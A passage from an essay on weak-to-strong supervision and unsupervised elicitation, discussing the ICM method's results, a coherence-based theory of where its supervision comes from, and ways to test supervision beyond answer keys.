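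The blog posts are a much better test of the ceiling claim. The answer key did not depend on anyone's judgement of the posts, and the five people the researchers hired were right only about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% without any of their labels. The task is narrow and people don't practise it, but the model was clearly better at it than its would-be raters.

The team also used ICM to train a chat assistant. They labeled 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet against it. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in its products. The two scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels were especially good in those two areas.

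However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models rather than an answer key. In a direct test of the two reward models at this model size, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM one.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining suggests that preference. The method can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. They also could not check whether the pretraining data contained the benchmarks, although the models did little better than chance on them before training. They expect people to keep checking that a model has understood a concept as intended.

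### Where the supervision comes from

If nobody labels anything, it is a little mysterious that accuracy improves. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set together:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + …

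ICM's score is a close relative, in which each answer depends on all the others and not only on the earlier ones.

In their example, a model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%. Mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of 17.5%, as does each of three other combinations. When each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%) and ketchup is more likely on fries, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair.

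A coherent set of answers is also one that takes few bits to write down, given the model. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for training that combines some correct labels with a preference for coherence. With N correct labels, and with 95% confidence, accuracy is at least

1 − √((4B + 11.5) / N)

where B is the number of bits needed to write down the true answers. With 10,000 labels, the guarantee is about 80% if the truth takes 100 bits and about 60% if it takes 400. The more surprising the truth is to the pretrained model, the less the method promises. For training with no correct labels at all, which is what ICM does, they have a conjecture and not a theorem.

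Their answer to the mystery is that the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior". A critic of RLHF can use this to argue that the model still relies on human judgement indirectly, because people wrote the pretraining text. People also chose the task and the words that describe it, such as "helpful, harmless, and honest".

Dong Lao makes a similar point about computer vision in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (2026). Photographers centre their subjects, and pictures of cups on the web tend to show the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures has learned from people's choices even if nobody labelled the pictures. Lao adds that some of what a model learns this way, such as geometry and motion, is not human bias.

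The same distinction applies to text. A model absorbs some human judgements from text, such as what counts as helpful. People have written about that at length, and ICM could not have labelled replies without their writing. A model can also learn regularities that nobody needs to have judged. For example, men and women differ, on average, in how they write blog posts, and a model can learn this from the posts themselves, much as someone can find in a doctor's records a side effect that the doctor never noticed.

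So the critic is right that these methods do not escape human influence and can inherit human errors. If a model reads mostly text in which every fourth year is a leap year, the labels that fit together best may contain the same error. TruthfulQA suggests that this is not inevitable, since the model did well on common misconceptions, presumably because the text also contains the corrections. But the critic's reply does not save the ceiling claim, which was about the people who supply the ratings, and a rater who cannot tell which post a man wrote does not get better at it just because other people's writing contains the clues.

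### Beyond the answer key

Every success in this section depends on having an answer available from some source: the result of a chess game, a published solution, or a blogger's description of themselves. Sandwiching experiments need experts to provide the answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no correct labels to compare with when tasks are too hard for people to evaluate.

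Without an answer key, a student that is better than its supervisor can look the same as one that is worse. Suppose a supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a student disagrees with it on 30 of the 100. The student scores 78 if it is right on 24 of those 30, but 42 if it is right on only 6. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which happened, because there are 30 disagreements in both cases.

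Extrapolating from questions with answer keys to questions without them therefore needs other kinds of evidence. One kind is a trend that researchers can use to make correct predictions. They could measure how much of the gap is recovered for several pairs of models, predict the result for a pair with a wider gap than any they had tried, and only then look at the key. They would have to fix the method beforehand, which the agents with unlimited scoring did not do. A run of accurate predictions would be some reason to trust the next one, though a trend can break at the point where people can no longer check it.

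The supervisors should also make the kinds of mistakes people make. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. If students copied the children's errors far more readily than small models' errors, the existing figures would be too optimistic. It would also help to predict where a method will fail, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues did with the poems about the sun.

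The most persuasive evidence might come from questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Researchers could train a model with weak supervision to predict the results of ongoing clinical trials, or whether open conjectures are true, and seal its answers until the trial results are published or a proof checker accepts a proof. The model could not have learned those answers from its raters or its pretraining text. The method would be slow, and it would cover only questions that are eventually settled, which may well be easier than those that never are.
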